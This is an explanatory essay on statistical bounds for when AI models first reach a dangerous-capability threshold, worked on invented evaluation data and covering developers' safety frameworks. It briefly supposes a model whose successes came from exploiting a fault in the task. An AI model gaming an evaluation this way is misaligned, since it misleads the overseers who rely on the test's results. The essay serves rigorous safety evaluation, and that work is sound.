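# Estimating when an AI capability threshold is first reached: confidence bounds for noisy scaling evaluations

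## What a first crossing is and why noise makes it hard to locate

Companies that train the most advanced AI models test each new model for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help with a cyberattack. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a framework in which capability thresholds trigger stronger security and deployment controls, according to the survey in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026). Here, a threshold is a score, fixed before testing, at which a capability counts as reached. Developers and regulators want to know which model reached it first, or how large a model has to be to reach it. Answering these questions requires statistics because every score is based on a limited number of attempts and larger models do not always score higher.

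The following data set is invented. Seven models differ in scale, defined here as the base-10 logarithm of training compute, so an increase of 0.5 means roughly three times as much compute. Each model attempts the same kind of task 200 times, and the threshold is a success rate of 20%.

| Scale (log10 training compute) | Successes in 200 attempts (invented) | Measured score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 23.0 | 4 | 2% |
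| 23.5 | 10 | 5% |
| 24.0 | 22 | 11% |
| 24.5 | 42 | 21% |
| 25.0 | 34 | 17% |
| 25.5 | 70 | 35% |
| 26.0 | 104 | 52% |

The measured score passes 20% at 24.5, drops to 17% at 25.0 and passes again at 25.5. Which model reached the threshold first?

The first model in the table to score above the threshold is the one at 24.5, but it had only 42 successes in 200 attempts and needed 40. If the models at 24.5 and 25.0 both had long-run success rates of 19%, just below the threshold, each would average 38 successes, with a standard deviation of about 5.5. Their observed counts, 42 and 34, are each four away from 38, so neither would be surprising, and the model at 25.5 would be the first to have reached the threshold. If both rates were instead 21%, the model at 24.5 would already have reached it, and the count of 34 would be moderately unlucky, about 1.4 standard deviations low. The model at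 25.0 could also really be worse at the task than the smaller one. Two hundred attempts per model are too few to tell which of these explanations is right.

### The capability curve and the first crossing

Sorting this out requires keeping the measured score apart from the true score, which is the success rate a model would show over unlimited attempts under the stated test conditions. Write f(x) for the true score of a model at scale x. This function is the capability curve. With c for the threshold, the first crossing is

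τ = inf{x : f(x) ≥ c},

the smallest scale at which the true score is at or above the threshold. (The infimum, "inf", does the work of a minimum and also copes with curves that jump.) If the curve never gets there, τ is infinite. Bastian and Dette (2025), in *Multiscale detection of practically significant changes in a gradually varying time series*, study the same quantity with time on the horizontal axis: the first moment at which an average has moved a set distance from its past level, for instance 1.5 degrees Celsius of warming.

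The definition doesn't require f to keep rising. If f is non-monotone, meaning that it falls somewhere, the first crossing can differ from the sustained crossing, which is the smallest scale from which the true score stays at or above the threshold. The measured scores in the invented data follow this pattern. The first tested model to pass is at scale 24.5, but every tested model passes only from 25.5 onward.

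The first crossing is also a property of the curve rather than of any tested model. If the true score climbs smoothly from 11% at 24.0 to 21% at 24.5, it reaches 20% between those scales, where no model was trained. So even without noise, the first measured crossing (the smallest tested scale with a measured score of at least c) would usually come a little late, by up to the gap between neighbouring models if the curve rises steadily. Noise can instead make it come early, and by much more than that gap.

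### Coverage, and two kinds of limit

A single best guess for τ doesn't show all this, so the usual remedy is a confidence set, a rule that turns the test results into a range of scales meant to contain τ. Its coverage is how often the range contains τ over repeated use. A rule with 95% coverage misses τ one time in twenty on average, and nobody can tell from a single data set whether its range is one of the misses. The percentage therefore describes the rule, not the probability that τ lies in the particular range it produced.

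The same idea applies to each model's score, where an upper and a lower limit enclose the true success rate. If each of the seven models has its own 95% limits and the errors in their tests are independent, the chance that all seven pairs of limits hold is 0.95⁷, or about 0.70, so at least one pair is wrong about 30% of the time. These limits are pointwise, meaning that they hold with the stated probability at one scale. Simultaneous limits hold at all scales together with the stated probability, so they have to be wider. For all seven pairs to hold 95% of the time, each pair needs a confidence level of about 99.3%, which makes the limits more than a third wider under the usual normal approximation.

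Locating a first crossing generally requires simultaneous limits, because saying that the curve first reaches 20% at a given scale is also a claim about every smaller scale. Ren, Telschow and Schwartzman (2022), in *Inverse set estimation and inversion of simultaneous confidence intervals*, explain how to get from such limits to a statement about where a curve is above a threshold c. If all the limits hold, the true score has reached c wherever the lower limit is at or above c, and has not reached it wherever the upper limit is below c. The remaining scales are undecided. The chance of any mistake in this sorting is at most 5%. Ren and colleagues used the method to mark the regions of North America where a climate model puts the rise in summer temperature above a chosen number of degrees. *Confidence Sets for a level set in linear regression* (2022) obtains sets of this kind from simultaneous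 limits around a regression function. The sorted scales give bounds on the first crossing, though how tight those bounds are depends on what one assumes about the curve between the tested models.

### Why the first measured crossing tends to come too early

Imagine ten models on a flat stretch of the capability curve, each with a true score of 15%. None has reached the 20% threshold. Each makes 200 attempts, and a model seems to have crossed if it succeeds 40 times or more. For one model the chance of that is an exact binomial sum:

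P(X ≥ 40) = Σ C(200, k) · 0.15^k · 0.85^(200−k), for k from 40 to 200, = 0.0335,

where C(200, k) is the number of ways of choosing which k of the 200 attempts succeed. One false crossing in thirty tests sounds tolerable. But the first measured crossing is the earliest success in a whole series, and any of the ten models can supply it:

1 − (1 − 0.0335)^10 = 0.289.

So the chance that at least one of the ten scores 20% or more is about 29%, even though no model's true score is within five percentage points of the threshold. When that happens, anyone who records the first pass and stops looking will date the crossing to a model that is still below the threshold.

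The result depends heavily on how close to the threshold the flat stretch runs. The same sum with other true scores gives:

| True score of all ten models | Chance that a given model measures 20% or more | Chance that at least one of the ten does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.002% | 0.02% |
| 15% | 3.4% | 28.9% |
| 18% | 25.6% | 94.8% |

A steep curve puts only one or two models between 15% and 20%, where a model can pass by luck, while a flat curve puts many models there, each with its own chance of a lucky run. More attempts help a lot when the true score is 15%. With 800 attempts per model, the chance that any of ten such models passes falls below one in a thousand. More attempts help much less at 19.5%, and a model whose true score is exactly on the threshold passes about half the time however many attempts it gets (52.8% with 200). *Risk-Calibrated Process Capability Approval with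 Finite Samples* (2026) derives the same result for factories, where "capability" means how reliably a process keeps within tolerance and a process is approved if it meets a fixed cut-off.

Bastian and Dette quantify how a flatter curve makes the crossing harder to locate. They consider a curve whose gap below the threshold shrinks like a constant times (τ − x)^κ as x approaches the crossing τ, where a larger κ means a flatter approach. Up to logarithmic factors, an error of size δ in the score produces an error of order δ^(1/κ) in the location of the crossing. If κ is 1, halving the location error requires halving the score error, which takes about four times as many observations. If κ is 2, the score error must fall to a quarter, which takes about sixteen times as many.

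Their simulations also show that estimates of the first crossing tend to be early but are not always. The test curve was a rising wave on a time axis from 0 to 1, with its true first crossing at 0.79. With 500 observations per run, some estimates fell near 0.57, at an earlier peak that rose only about 70% of the way to the threshold. This happened partly because their estimator accepts values slightly below the threshold to allow for noise. With 200 observations and independent errors, the average estimate on the same curve was too late, at 0.86.

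### Two errors, and the bound that guards against each

Placing the crossing too late means treating a capable model as safe. A model with a true score of 25% has about a 4% chance of measuring below 20% in 200 attempts, and the risk is far greater for rare behaviour. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calls this error false certification and calculates its probability for public suites of harmful requests. If a model produces a harmful answer once in a thousand requests, a suite of 313 prompts has a 73.1% chance of finding none. Reducing that chance to below 5% takes about 3,000 prompts.

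Placing the crossing too early instead harms the developer, which restricts or delays a model that is below the threshold and pays for unnecessary security.

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that overlooking a model that pushes a malicious user past a catastrophic threshold is worse than raising a false alarm. They are writing about experiments that measure how much an AI model adds to a person's ability to do harm. Behavioural scientists usually worry more about false alarms, but Vaccaro and colleagues want these experiments to give priority to avoiding misses, with samples large enough to give at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter for safety. This seems right for catastrophic harms, but whoever chooses the confidence level must still decide how many false alarms are acceptable to avoid missing one dangerous model.

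The two errors call for separate bounds on τ. A 95% lower bound L guards against placing the crossing too late. A developer who treats only models below L as short of the threshold will wrongly clear a capable model in at most 5% of applications. This holds even if the curve is not monotone, because by definition no scale below the first crossing reaches the threshold. A 95% upper bound U guards against placing the crossing too early. Someone who waits until scale U to announce that the threshold has been reached will be wrong at most 5% of the time. But U supports only the claim that the curve has reached the threshold by that scale. If the curve is not monotone, the model at U may be below the threshold again.

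The first measured crossing provides neither kind of protection. In the invented data it is 24.5, with no associated error rate.

### Where the statistics come from

The problem of locating a crossing is older than AI. A chemist who calibrates an instrument measures its response to samples of known concentration, fits a curve, and then reads the curve backwards to find the concentration behind a new response. Toxicologists do much the same to find the benchmark dose, at which a harmful response reaches a preset level. Hait (2026), in *Is the Linear Threshold Good Enough?*, treats these, along with break-even prices and reliability limits, as one problem, which is to estimate a function, fix a target and solve for the crossing. *Threshold estimation based on a p-value framework in dose-response and regression settings* (2011) estimates the point where a response first leaves its baseline.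 It proves that its estimator converges to the true value but leaves confidence intervals as an open question. The closest parallel is estimating the shelf life of drugs. FDA's *Q1E Evaluation of Stability Data* (2004), guidance from the US drug regulator, recommends finding the earliest time at which the 95% confidence limit for the mean meets the acceptance criterion. In one of its examples, a breakdown product may not exceed 1.4%, the manufacturer has 12 months of data, and the upper confidence limit around the fitted line reaches 1.4% at 31 months, which supports a proposed shelf life of 24 months. The 31 months is a lower bound on the time of first crossing. FDA's *Q1 Stability Testing of Drug Substances and Drug Products* (2025), a draft that consolidates the older guidance, keeps this rule. However, the rule depends on a fitted line and on a product known to build up with time, and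 no similar chemistry ensures that a larger model scores higher than a smaller one.

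## Fixing the threshold, the scale and the target before testing

A drug manufacturer estimating a shelf life starts with an acceptance limit, a time axis in months and a rule for determining when the limit is reached. An AI developer has to decide for itself what score counts as reaching a capability, which scale to place the models on, and which of several possible crossings to locate. On the invented data, modest changes to any of these choices change the estimate substantially, so a developer who makes them after seeing the results can largely choose the estimate.

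### From written thresholds to numbers

Most published thresholds are verbal descriptions. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, the first chemical and biological threshold is reached when an AI system can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background make and use weapons capable of catastrophic damage. A higher threshold is reached when a model could stand in for one of a small number of world-leading specialists, though Anthropic notes in a footnote that "small" could mean hundreds. The policy attaches no test or score to either threshold.

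Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is closer to numerical. Anthropic counts it as met if models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five, or if AI progress runs at twice its earlier rate, plausibly because of automation. The factor of five does not specify how to establish that a model can replace a research staff. A single model's score cannot show whether progress has doubled, because that is a trend across models.

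OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two capability levels, High and Critical. OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches High until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk, and a model that reaches Critical needs safeguards during development too. Under Version 2, from April 2025, a model reaches High for cyberattacks if it removes bottlenecks to scaling them up, for example by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets". In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said this framework was still the foundation of its approach. In August, OpenAI applied it to a new model and concluded from test results and expert assessments that it could not rule out the model having Critical cyber capabilities.

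Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework (September 2025) sets its cyber threshold at enough help with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the three companies' wordings and notes that Anthropic has had no cyber threshold since its February 2026 rewrite. Vague wording like DeepMind's is common. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded twelve companies' frameworks, and every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. The frameworks often used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without any measurable condition. That review predates the 2026 rewrites, but Anthropic still writes that it cannot give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed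 a threshold.

Irregular's *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* describes one way to turn "reasonably hardened" into a figure such as 20%. The tester fixes a success rate in advance (10%, say), sorts tasks by difficulty, runs each several times, and finds the difficulty at which the model's success rate falls to that level. This gives a capability level for one model. To compare successive models, the tester can instead fix the difficulty, based on a threat model (an account of who would do what with the AI), and score each model by its success rate on tasks of that difficulty.

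The threshold success rate should depend on the consequences of failure for the attacker. If failed attempts use few resources and go unnoticed, even 20% may be too high, because eleven independent attempts at that rate give a 91% chance of at least one success. A higher threshold makes more sense if the first failure alerts the defender.

Evaluators also need to fix the burden of proof before testing. Under OpenAI's "cannot rule out" standard, a model triggers safeguards when the upper confidence limit on its score is at or above the threshold. Under a "has reached" standard, the lower limit must be at or above the threshold, which takes a higher measured score or many more attempts. Two companies with the same 20% threshold could classify the same model differently solely because they use different standards.

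### A score on a test and harm in the world

Even an exact score threshold is a threshold on a proxy. Anterola and colleagues write the expected yearly harm from one kind of attack as

E[H] = N × P × h,

where N is the number of attempts per year, P the chance that an attempt succeeds and h the harm per success. A test informs P at best. The other two factors depend on who has the model and what they attack, and Anterola and colleagues represent access by a multiplier that is 1 for a model available through a public interface, lower for restricted access and possibly higher for a model whose weights anyone can download.

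The threshold should therefore depend on the release plan. If harm is proportional to the score and releasing the weights doubles exposure, keeping the expected harm the same requires halving the threshold from 20% to 10%. In the invented data, this moves the first measured crossing from 24.5 to 24.0.

P is hard to measure with a test. A real attack succeeds only if every step in a chain works. A model that completes each of ten steps 90% of the time, given that the earlier steps succeeded, completes the chain only 35% of the time, so high scores on separate skills can overstate what it can do alone. Low scores on the whole chain can understate how much the model helps a human attacker, who may be able to do the one step at which it fails. A forum commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objects to OpenAI's High cyber threshold because models might greatly strengthen human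 attackers well before they automate anything.

For now, the practical course is to fix a test score as a proxy for harm and publish the threat model that connects the two. A threshold set directly in units of harm would be difficult to apply. For cyberattacks, Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate of about $500 billion in worldwide damage a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. California's law counts damage above $1 billion as catastrophic. The two figures measure different things, but an extra $1 billion would be very hard to detect against a baseline with a $900 billion range of uncertainty. Anterola and colleagues describe their parameter values as illustrative, and they found too little evidence to propose a number for biological weapons.

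### Choosing the scale

Developers know roughly how much compute they will use to train a model before they start, so a regulator can write a rule around training compute. It ranks models well if they differ in little else. But post-training, the further training that teaches a raw model to follow instructions and work through problems, can raise scores a good deal while adding little to the total. Better algorithms improve performance with the same compute. Inference compute, which the model uses while answering, does not count towards training compute.

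One fix is to convert these gains into "effective" compute. In Anthropic's worked example, tripling both compute and algorithmic efficiency increases effective compute ninefold. This conversion can change the order of the models in the invented data. Suppose the model at 24.5 had received post-training worth a fourfold increase in compute and the others had received none. Its effective scale would be 24.5 + log10(4) = 25.1, just above the model at 25.0. In the new order, the measured scores are 2%, 5%, 11%, 17%, 21%, 35% and 52%, with no dip. But the factor of four is an estimate, and someone who makes it after seeing the scores can create or remove a dip.

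Inference compute is harder to include in the scale because the same model can run on a small budget or a large one. The invented model at 24.0 succeeds on 11% of attempts. If it had two independent attempts at each task and needed only one success, it would succeed about 1 − 0.89² = 21% of the time, and the first measured crossing would move down to 24.0. The stated test conditions should therefore include the inference budget.

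A composite capability index combines scores from many benchmarks into one number, so it reflects post-training and algorithmic gains without separate estimates of each. However, the index has its own measurement error. If it also includes the test that defines the threshold, a lucky run on that test raises a model on both axes, so the index works best when it leaves that test out.

The choice of models can matter as much as the choice of index. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on measurements of progress at Anthropic, thezvi notes that someone who plots only public models can argue for a single jump with no other change of pace. Adding recent internal models raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 times to about 1.9 times.

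Plotting scores by release date addresses the public's usual question of when a capability arrived. But developers often release small, cheap models after large ones, so the scores rise and fall even if AI development isn't going backwards. Keeping only the record-holders removes the falls but brings back the bias towards early crossings, because some records are lucky runs. Developers also have models for some time before releasing them.

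The order of one developer's own models is the most modest choice of scale. It avoids comparisons between companies that prompt and test differently, and it fits the decision a safety framework requires about the next model. However, an order doesn't measure the distances between models. A developer can report that the crossing lies between its third and fourth models, but it cannot interpolate between them or say how far away the next one is. An order is enough for triggering safeguards, but forecasts need a scale based on compute or an index.

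### Which crossing?

Developers who write that a threshold "has been reached" can mean several things. The invented measured scores give a different location for each, if one joins neighbouring scores with straight lines and ignores noise for the moment:

| Target | Location in the invented data |
| --- | --- |
| The curve leaves chance level (taking 2% as the success rate from guessing) | between 23.0 and 23.5 |
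| First crossing of the curve | 24.45 |
| First tested model at the threshold | 24.5 |
| Sustained crossing of the curve | 25.08 |
| First tested model from which all later ones are at the threshold | 25.5 |

The four answers that concern the 20% threshold span a factor of eleven in training compute.

The first tested model at the threshold is the right target for a decision about a particular model, but it depends on which models the developer happened to train. If nobody had built the model at 24.5, the first one at the threshold would be the model at 25.5, with ten times the compute, even though the underlying capability would be the same. The first crossing of the curve depends less on which models were trained, so it is the better target for a regulator who wants to know how large a model has to be before it needs testing. However, it requires an assumption about the curve between the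 tested scales. The sustained crossing suits a claim that every model above some size has the capability, but it depends on models that don't exist yet, because the score could fall again beyond 26.0.

A recent case at Anthropic shows how much two of these readings can differ. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company wrote in a document dated 9 November that it did not consider its newest released model to have met the automated research threshold. On 10 November it told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Both statements can be correct, because the first is about a tested model and the second is about where a trend is heading.

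Estimating where scores first rise above chance is a separate, harder problem. *Threshold estimation based on a p-value framework in dose-response and regression settings* defines it as finding the point d such that the curve equals a baseline up to d and stays above it afterwards. The paper calls d the threshold, but here that word means a score. The first place where the fitted curve exceeds the baseline fails as an estimate of d because the true score on the flat stretch is exactly at the baseline, so noise can push the fit above it almost anywhere. Sen, Banerjee and Michailidis (2018), in *Threshold estimation based on a P-value framework*, note that even when the fit is forced never to fall, its first rise usually comes far too early.

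Their alternative is to test at each scale whether the score is above the baseline and to compute a p-value, the probability of a result at least as high if the model were only at the baseline. Along the flat stretch, the p-values scatter evenly between 0 and 1, with an average of one half. Beyond d, they shrink towards 0 as the number of attempts grows. A step function that equals one half before its break and 0 after it is then fitted to the p-values, and the break that fits best is the estimate of d. If guessing succeeds 2% of the time, the invented data give exact binomial p-values of 0.57 at 23.0, 0.007 at 23.5 and practically 0 from 24.0 on, so the best-fitting step function breaks after 23.0. If the tasks cannot be solved by guessing, a single success shows that a model is above chance, so the smallest model, with four successes, is already above it.

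This target is useful as an early warning. Anthropic suggests that earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds might sensibly trigger lighter measures. But a model that has just begun to score above chance can still be far below a dangerous score. In the invented data, reaching the dangerous score takes at least nine times as much compute.

### When the threshold or the test changes after the results

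Raising the threshold only slightly, from 20% to 22%, moves the first measured crossing in the invented data from 24.5 to 25.5, a tenfold increase in compute, because the model at 24.5 scored 21%. A developer who wanted to avoid restrictions on that model would need only a plausible argument for adding two points to the threshold.

Changing the test set after testing can also change the result. Suppose a reviewer rechecks the same model's 42 successes, decides that three exploited a fault in the task and removes them. That leaves 39 successes in 197 attempts, or 19.8%. The reviewer may be right about all three, but checking only the successes for faults can only lower the score. Nobody has checked whether faulty tasks also caused some of the failures.

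Choosing among several tests has a cost that one can calculate. The 4% chance that a model with a true score of 25% measures below the threshold rises to about 12% if the developer has three independent and equally defensible versions of the test and needs only one of them to come out low. If the developer reports that version alone, readers will assume an error rate a third of the real one. (Limits built to hold for every threshold at once protect against a late change of threshold, but not against a change of test.)

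Anthropic's policy is the best-documented example of such changes, largely because the company publishes a change log. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original version defined capability levels and committed the company to pause if it could not put the matching safeguards in place. In October 2024 Anthropic turned its threshold for autonomous replication into a "checkpoint", which prompts further evaluation but no automatic safeguards. It said that capabilities at the level first considered did not warrant the stronger protections. Anthropic (2026) also acknowledges on its policy updates page that it replaced the autonomy tasks specified in the old policy before revising the policy, and argues that the new tasks were a stronger test.

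The automated research threshold has changed more recently. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that ruling out a crossing of the version then in force was becoming harder and required more subjective judgment than it would like. In July it revised the wording again. Under the new text, a constant or slowing pace of progress does not count as a crossing, even if the pace would have been far slower without AI tools. METR, an evaluation organisation, considers it plausible in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models Anthropic had on 15 July, a week after the revision took effect, had already crossed the threshold. None of this shows that Anthropic moved the threshold to escape a result, and in November it declared the threshold met anyway. But statements made before and after the July revision refer to different thresholds, so an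 outsider who wants to know when the crossing happened has to pick one wording and apply it throughout.

A developer can fix its test for one round of testing and still replace it in a later round. It can do this by pre-registration, which means lodging a dated plan with someone outside the team before the results exist. Anthropic gave up prespecified evaluations in 2024 because fixed tests can miss new risks or set off alarms too early, and because its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve each one in advance. These are serious reasons not to fix a test for years, and any test that models have nearly saturated does need replacing. When a developer adopts a better test, it can run the old models on it as well and report the crossing under both tests. Stelling and colleagues similarly argue that, without a change log and reasons for the changes, outsiders cannot easily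 tell whether a whole framework has been adapted or weakened.

### A specimen statement

A plan for the invented data could be as short as this:

> The threshold is a 20% success rate on version 1 of the test, with one try per attempt and a fixed inference budget. We explain the choice of 20% in the attached threat model. The scale is the base-10 logarithm of training compute, including post-training, and we will not adjust it for algorithmic efficiency. The target is the first crossing of the capability curve. We will report 95% lower and upper bounds on it, and we will not interpret them as bounds on the sustained crossing. We will test all seven models from 23.0 to 26.0 on this scale, released or not, with 200 attempts each, and report every model we test. Reviewers who cannot see the outcomes will decide which tasks are faulty, and we will remove those tasks for all models. We will apply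 safeguards to every model at or above the lower bound. We will date and explain any change made after the first result, and report the outcome with and without it.

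## Measuring one model against the threshold

Every bound on the first crossing starts from a single model's results on a limited number of attempts. In the invented data, the model at 24.0 succeeded in 22 of 200 attempts, a measured score of 11%. We need to check whether its true score could still be 20%.

### Exact score limits

Clopper and Pearson published the standard way to answer this in 1934. If a model has a true score p and its n attempts are independent, its number of successes X follows a binomial distribution. The upper score limit after k successes is the value of p at which a result of k or fewer has a probability of only 5%:

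P(X ≤ k) = Σ C(n, i) · p^i · (1−p)^(n−i), for i from 0 to k, = 0.05.

For 22 successes in 200 attempts, the solution is p = 15.3%. A model with that true score would get 22 or fewer successes in one test out of 20, and a model with a true score of 20% would do so in about one out of 2,000. So the tester can rule out that this model has reached the threshold, if the attempts are independent.

The upper limit has at least 95% coverage whatever the true score p is. It falls below p only when the observed count is so low that, under p, the probability of a count that low or lower is at most 5%. Together, these counts occur at most 5% of the time, so the limit misses no more often than that. Because counts are whole numbers, the actual error rate is usually a little lower. With 200 attempts and a true score of exactly 20%, it is 4.3%.

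Similarly, the lower score limit is the value of p at which k or more successes have a probability of 5%, which gives 7.6% for the model at 24.0. A spreadsheet can compute both limits as percentiles of beta distributions. The upper limit is the 95th percentile of the distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k, and the lower limit is the 5th percentile of the one with parameters k and n − k + 1. Each limit is one-sided with a 5% error, so together they form a 90% interval. Published 95% intervals usually leave 2.5% on each side, which would raise the upper limit here to 16.2%.

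A tester can also work backwards from the threshold. With 200 attempts, the tester can rule out a true score of 20% if the model succeeds 30 times or fewer, and can conclude that it has reached 20% if it succeeds 50 times or more. Counts from 31 to 49 are undecided. The models at 24.5 and 25.0 both fall in this range, the first with 42 successes (limits of 16.4% and 26.3%) and the second with 34 (limits of 12.8% and 22.0%). The model at 25.5 has a lower limit of 29.4%, so it has clearly reached the threshold. A "cannot rule out" standard therefore triggers safeguards at 31 successes, while a "has reached" standard requires 50.

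Models below the threshold can also fall in the undecided range. A model with a true score of 10% has about a 99% chance of 30 or fewer successes, but at 15% the chance is only about 55%. A developer who expects its model to score around 15% should plan for more than 200 attempts.

Many published error bars use a normal approximation instead, which adds a multiple of the standard error to the measured score. For the model at 24.0 it gives an upper limit of 14.6%, which is close enough. For a model with no successes, the estimated standard error is zero, so the upper limit is also zero, even though no number of failed attempts can prove that the true success rate is zero. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, accept the approximation for benchmarks with thousands of examples but argue that it understates uncertainty on small, specialised ones. Tests for dangerous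 capabilities are often small and specialised, so exact limits are the safer default.

### When a model never succeeds

With zero successes, the binomial sum has a single term, (1−p)^n. To rule out a true score of c at 95% confidence, n failures in a row must have a probability of at most 5% under c:

(1−c)^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1−c).

For a threshold of 20%, 14 failures are enough. For 1% the formula gives 298.07, so the tester needs 299. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* rounds this down to 298, which leaves the upper limit slightly above 1%. The upper limit after n failures is roughly 3/n, an approximation called the rule of three.

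If a model fails all ten of its attempts at a task, the upper confidence limit on its success rate is still 26%. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi derive exact tests for claims that a capability is absent and apply them to published evaluations. They report that several widely cited negative findings rest on too few trials to support the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims. The paper is listed on the website of ICML, a machine-learning conference, apparently as a workshop contribution, which usually means lighter review than for the main conference.

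An upper limit doesn't show how far a clean result should move someone's beliefs. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a July 2026 preprint that names no journal or conference, measures this with a likelihood ratio. It compares an elevated harm rate p with an acceptable rate half as large. After n harmless answers, the odds of the elevated rate shrink by the factor

Λ = [(1−p) / (1−p/2)]^n.

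With 520 prompts and p at 1%, Λ is about 0.07, so the odds fall almost fourteenfold. If p is 0.1%, Λ is 0.77 and the odds fall by only 23%.

The shift in odds a regulator needs depends on the stakes. A regulator who starts from even odds that the model is unsafe, and considers releasing an unsafe model a hundred times as bad as an unnecessary delay, needs those odds to fall a hundredfold. That takes about 900 clean prompts when the elevated rate is 1%, about 9,200 at 0.1% and about 92,000 at 0.01%. With at most 100,000 prompts, a clean result cannot even halve the odds if the elevated rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. This is a good argument against building ever larger prompt collections to test for very rare catastrophic behaviour.

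The preprint's most striking claim is that above a certain harm rate, seeing no harmful answers is stronger evidence than seeing one. The arithmetic is right, but the claim is less surprising than it sounds because both results are evidence for the lower rate. A model with a 1% harm rate would produce about five harmful answers to 520 prompts, so seeing only one favors the lower rate by a factor of almost seven.

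A developer usually tests for several capabilities at once. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi correct for this, and the simplest correction they use (Bonferroni's) divides the 5% error rate by the number of capabilities. With five capabilities and a 1% threshold, each test then needs 459 straight failures instead of 299. A developer needs the correction if it publishes a list of the capabilities it has ruled out and wants the whole list to be right 95% of the time. It doesn't need the correction if it releases a model only when all five tests rule out their thresholds, because the test for any threshold the model has reached still has at most a 5% chance of wrongly ruling it out.

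### Where the noise comes from

These formulas treat a test as a series of independent coin flips. Real scores vary for at least four reasons, and running more attempts reduces the variation from only some of them.

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. This is repeated-sampling noise, and running more attempts reduces it.

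The score also depends on which tasks were chosen, so a different set of twenty hacking challenges would have given a different score. The abstract of *A Statistical Approach to LLM Evaluation* treats questions as a sample from a larger unseen population, which is the right view whenever a claim goes beyond the tasks in the test.

Grading also introduces errors. Suppose a model has a true score of 21%, and the grader misses one success in ten and wrongly passes one failure in a hundred. The expected measured score is 0.21 × 0.9 + 0.79 × 0.01 = 19.7%, just below the threshold. Running more attempts would make this estimate more precise but would not remove the error. *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) reports growing evidence that some apparent plateaus in benchmark scores come from this kind of error rather than from limits in the models' abilities. Evaluators can correct for both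 error rates by having experts regrade a random sample of successes and failures.

Training the same design twice would produce two somewhat different models. This variation matters for the capability curve, because a single run may land above or below what is typical for its scale, but it doesn't matter for a decision about the model that exists. Suppose true scores varied between training runs with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. Sampling noise at 24.0 has a standard deviation of 2.2 points, so the total standard deviation would be 3.7. Quadrupling the number of attempts would reduce it only to 3.2.

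### Ten attempts at one task

Suppose the 200 attempts at each scale were really 20 tasks with 10 attempts each. Some tasks are easy for a model and others nearly impossible, so after a few attempts at one task, the remaining ones add little. Statisticians measure this by the intra-cluster correlation ρ, which is 0 if a model has the same success rate on every task and 1 if it always solves some tasks and never solves the others. The variance of the score is then larger than for independent attempts by the design effect,

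1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of attempts per task. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 3.7, and the 200 attempts are worth about 200 / 3.7 = 54 independent ones.

For the model at 24.0, a score of 11% on 54 attempts is about six successes, which gives an exact upper limit of about 21%. The tester can no longer rule out that this model has reached the threshold.

The calculation is a rule of thumb, because an exact binomial limit requires a whole number of independent attempts. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* recommends a beta-binomial model instead, which gives each task its own success rate. For the invented data, the upper limit under that model is just below 20% if ρ = 0.3 and just above 20% if ρ = 0.35. Twenty tasks are far too few to tell 0.3 from 0.35, so these results are not enough to clear the AI model.

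More attempts at the same tasks would hardly help. As m grows, the effective number of attempts approaches the number of tasks divided by ρ, or 20 / 0.3 ≈ 67. Two hundred different tasks with one attempt each would avoid the problem. Even if tasks are expensive to write, a tester should spend the budget on new tasks before repeating old ones.

All this assumes the claim is about tasks of this kind in general. If the threshold applies only to these 20 tasks, choosing them adds no noise, and the original limit of 15.3% still applies, though it is slightly too high. A plan that defines the threshold on "version 1 of the test" allows this narrower reading, but a claim about cyberattacks in general does not.

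Developers don't always report enough to tell which limit applies. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* gives an example from Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and reported that on four prompts the model had given a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. This gives an exact 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts that produce such a response. Readers can't calculate the share of responses, which matters more to someone using the model, because Anthropic did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful.

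Random sampling of tasks also limits what a tester can claim. In *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (ICML proceedings, 2026), Wu, Sima and Szpankowski prove that a finite test can certify a model's average performance on tasks drawn from a known distribution, with no assumptions about how the model works. But for several unrelated settings, the number of attempts must grow in proportion to the number of settings, so separate bounds for ten kinds of attack can take about ten times as many attempts as a bound for one.

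They also prove that black-box testing cannot, in general, certify a claim about every task in a large family, because a model can make no errors on the test and still fail on a small set of untested tasks. Testing can therefore check a threshold such as "20% of tasks of this kind", but it generally cannot confirm that a model "cannot carry out any attack of this kind".

### Stopping early

A tester can let the results determine when to stop, rather than fixing the number of trials in advance. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi propose a sequential test that needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent. It builds on the sequential probability ratio test, which compares two hypotheses as results come in and stops once the evidence favours one strongly enough.

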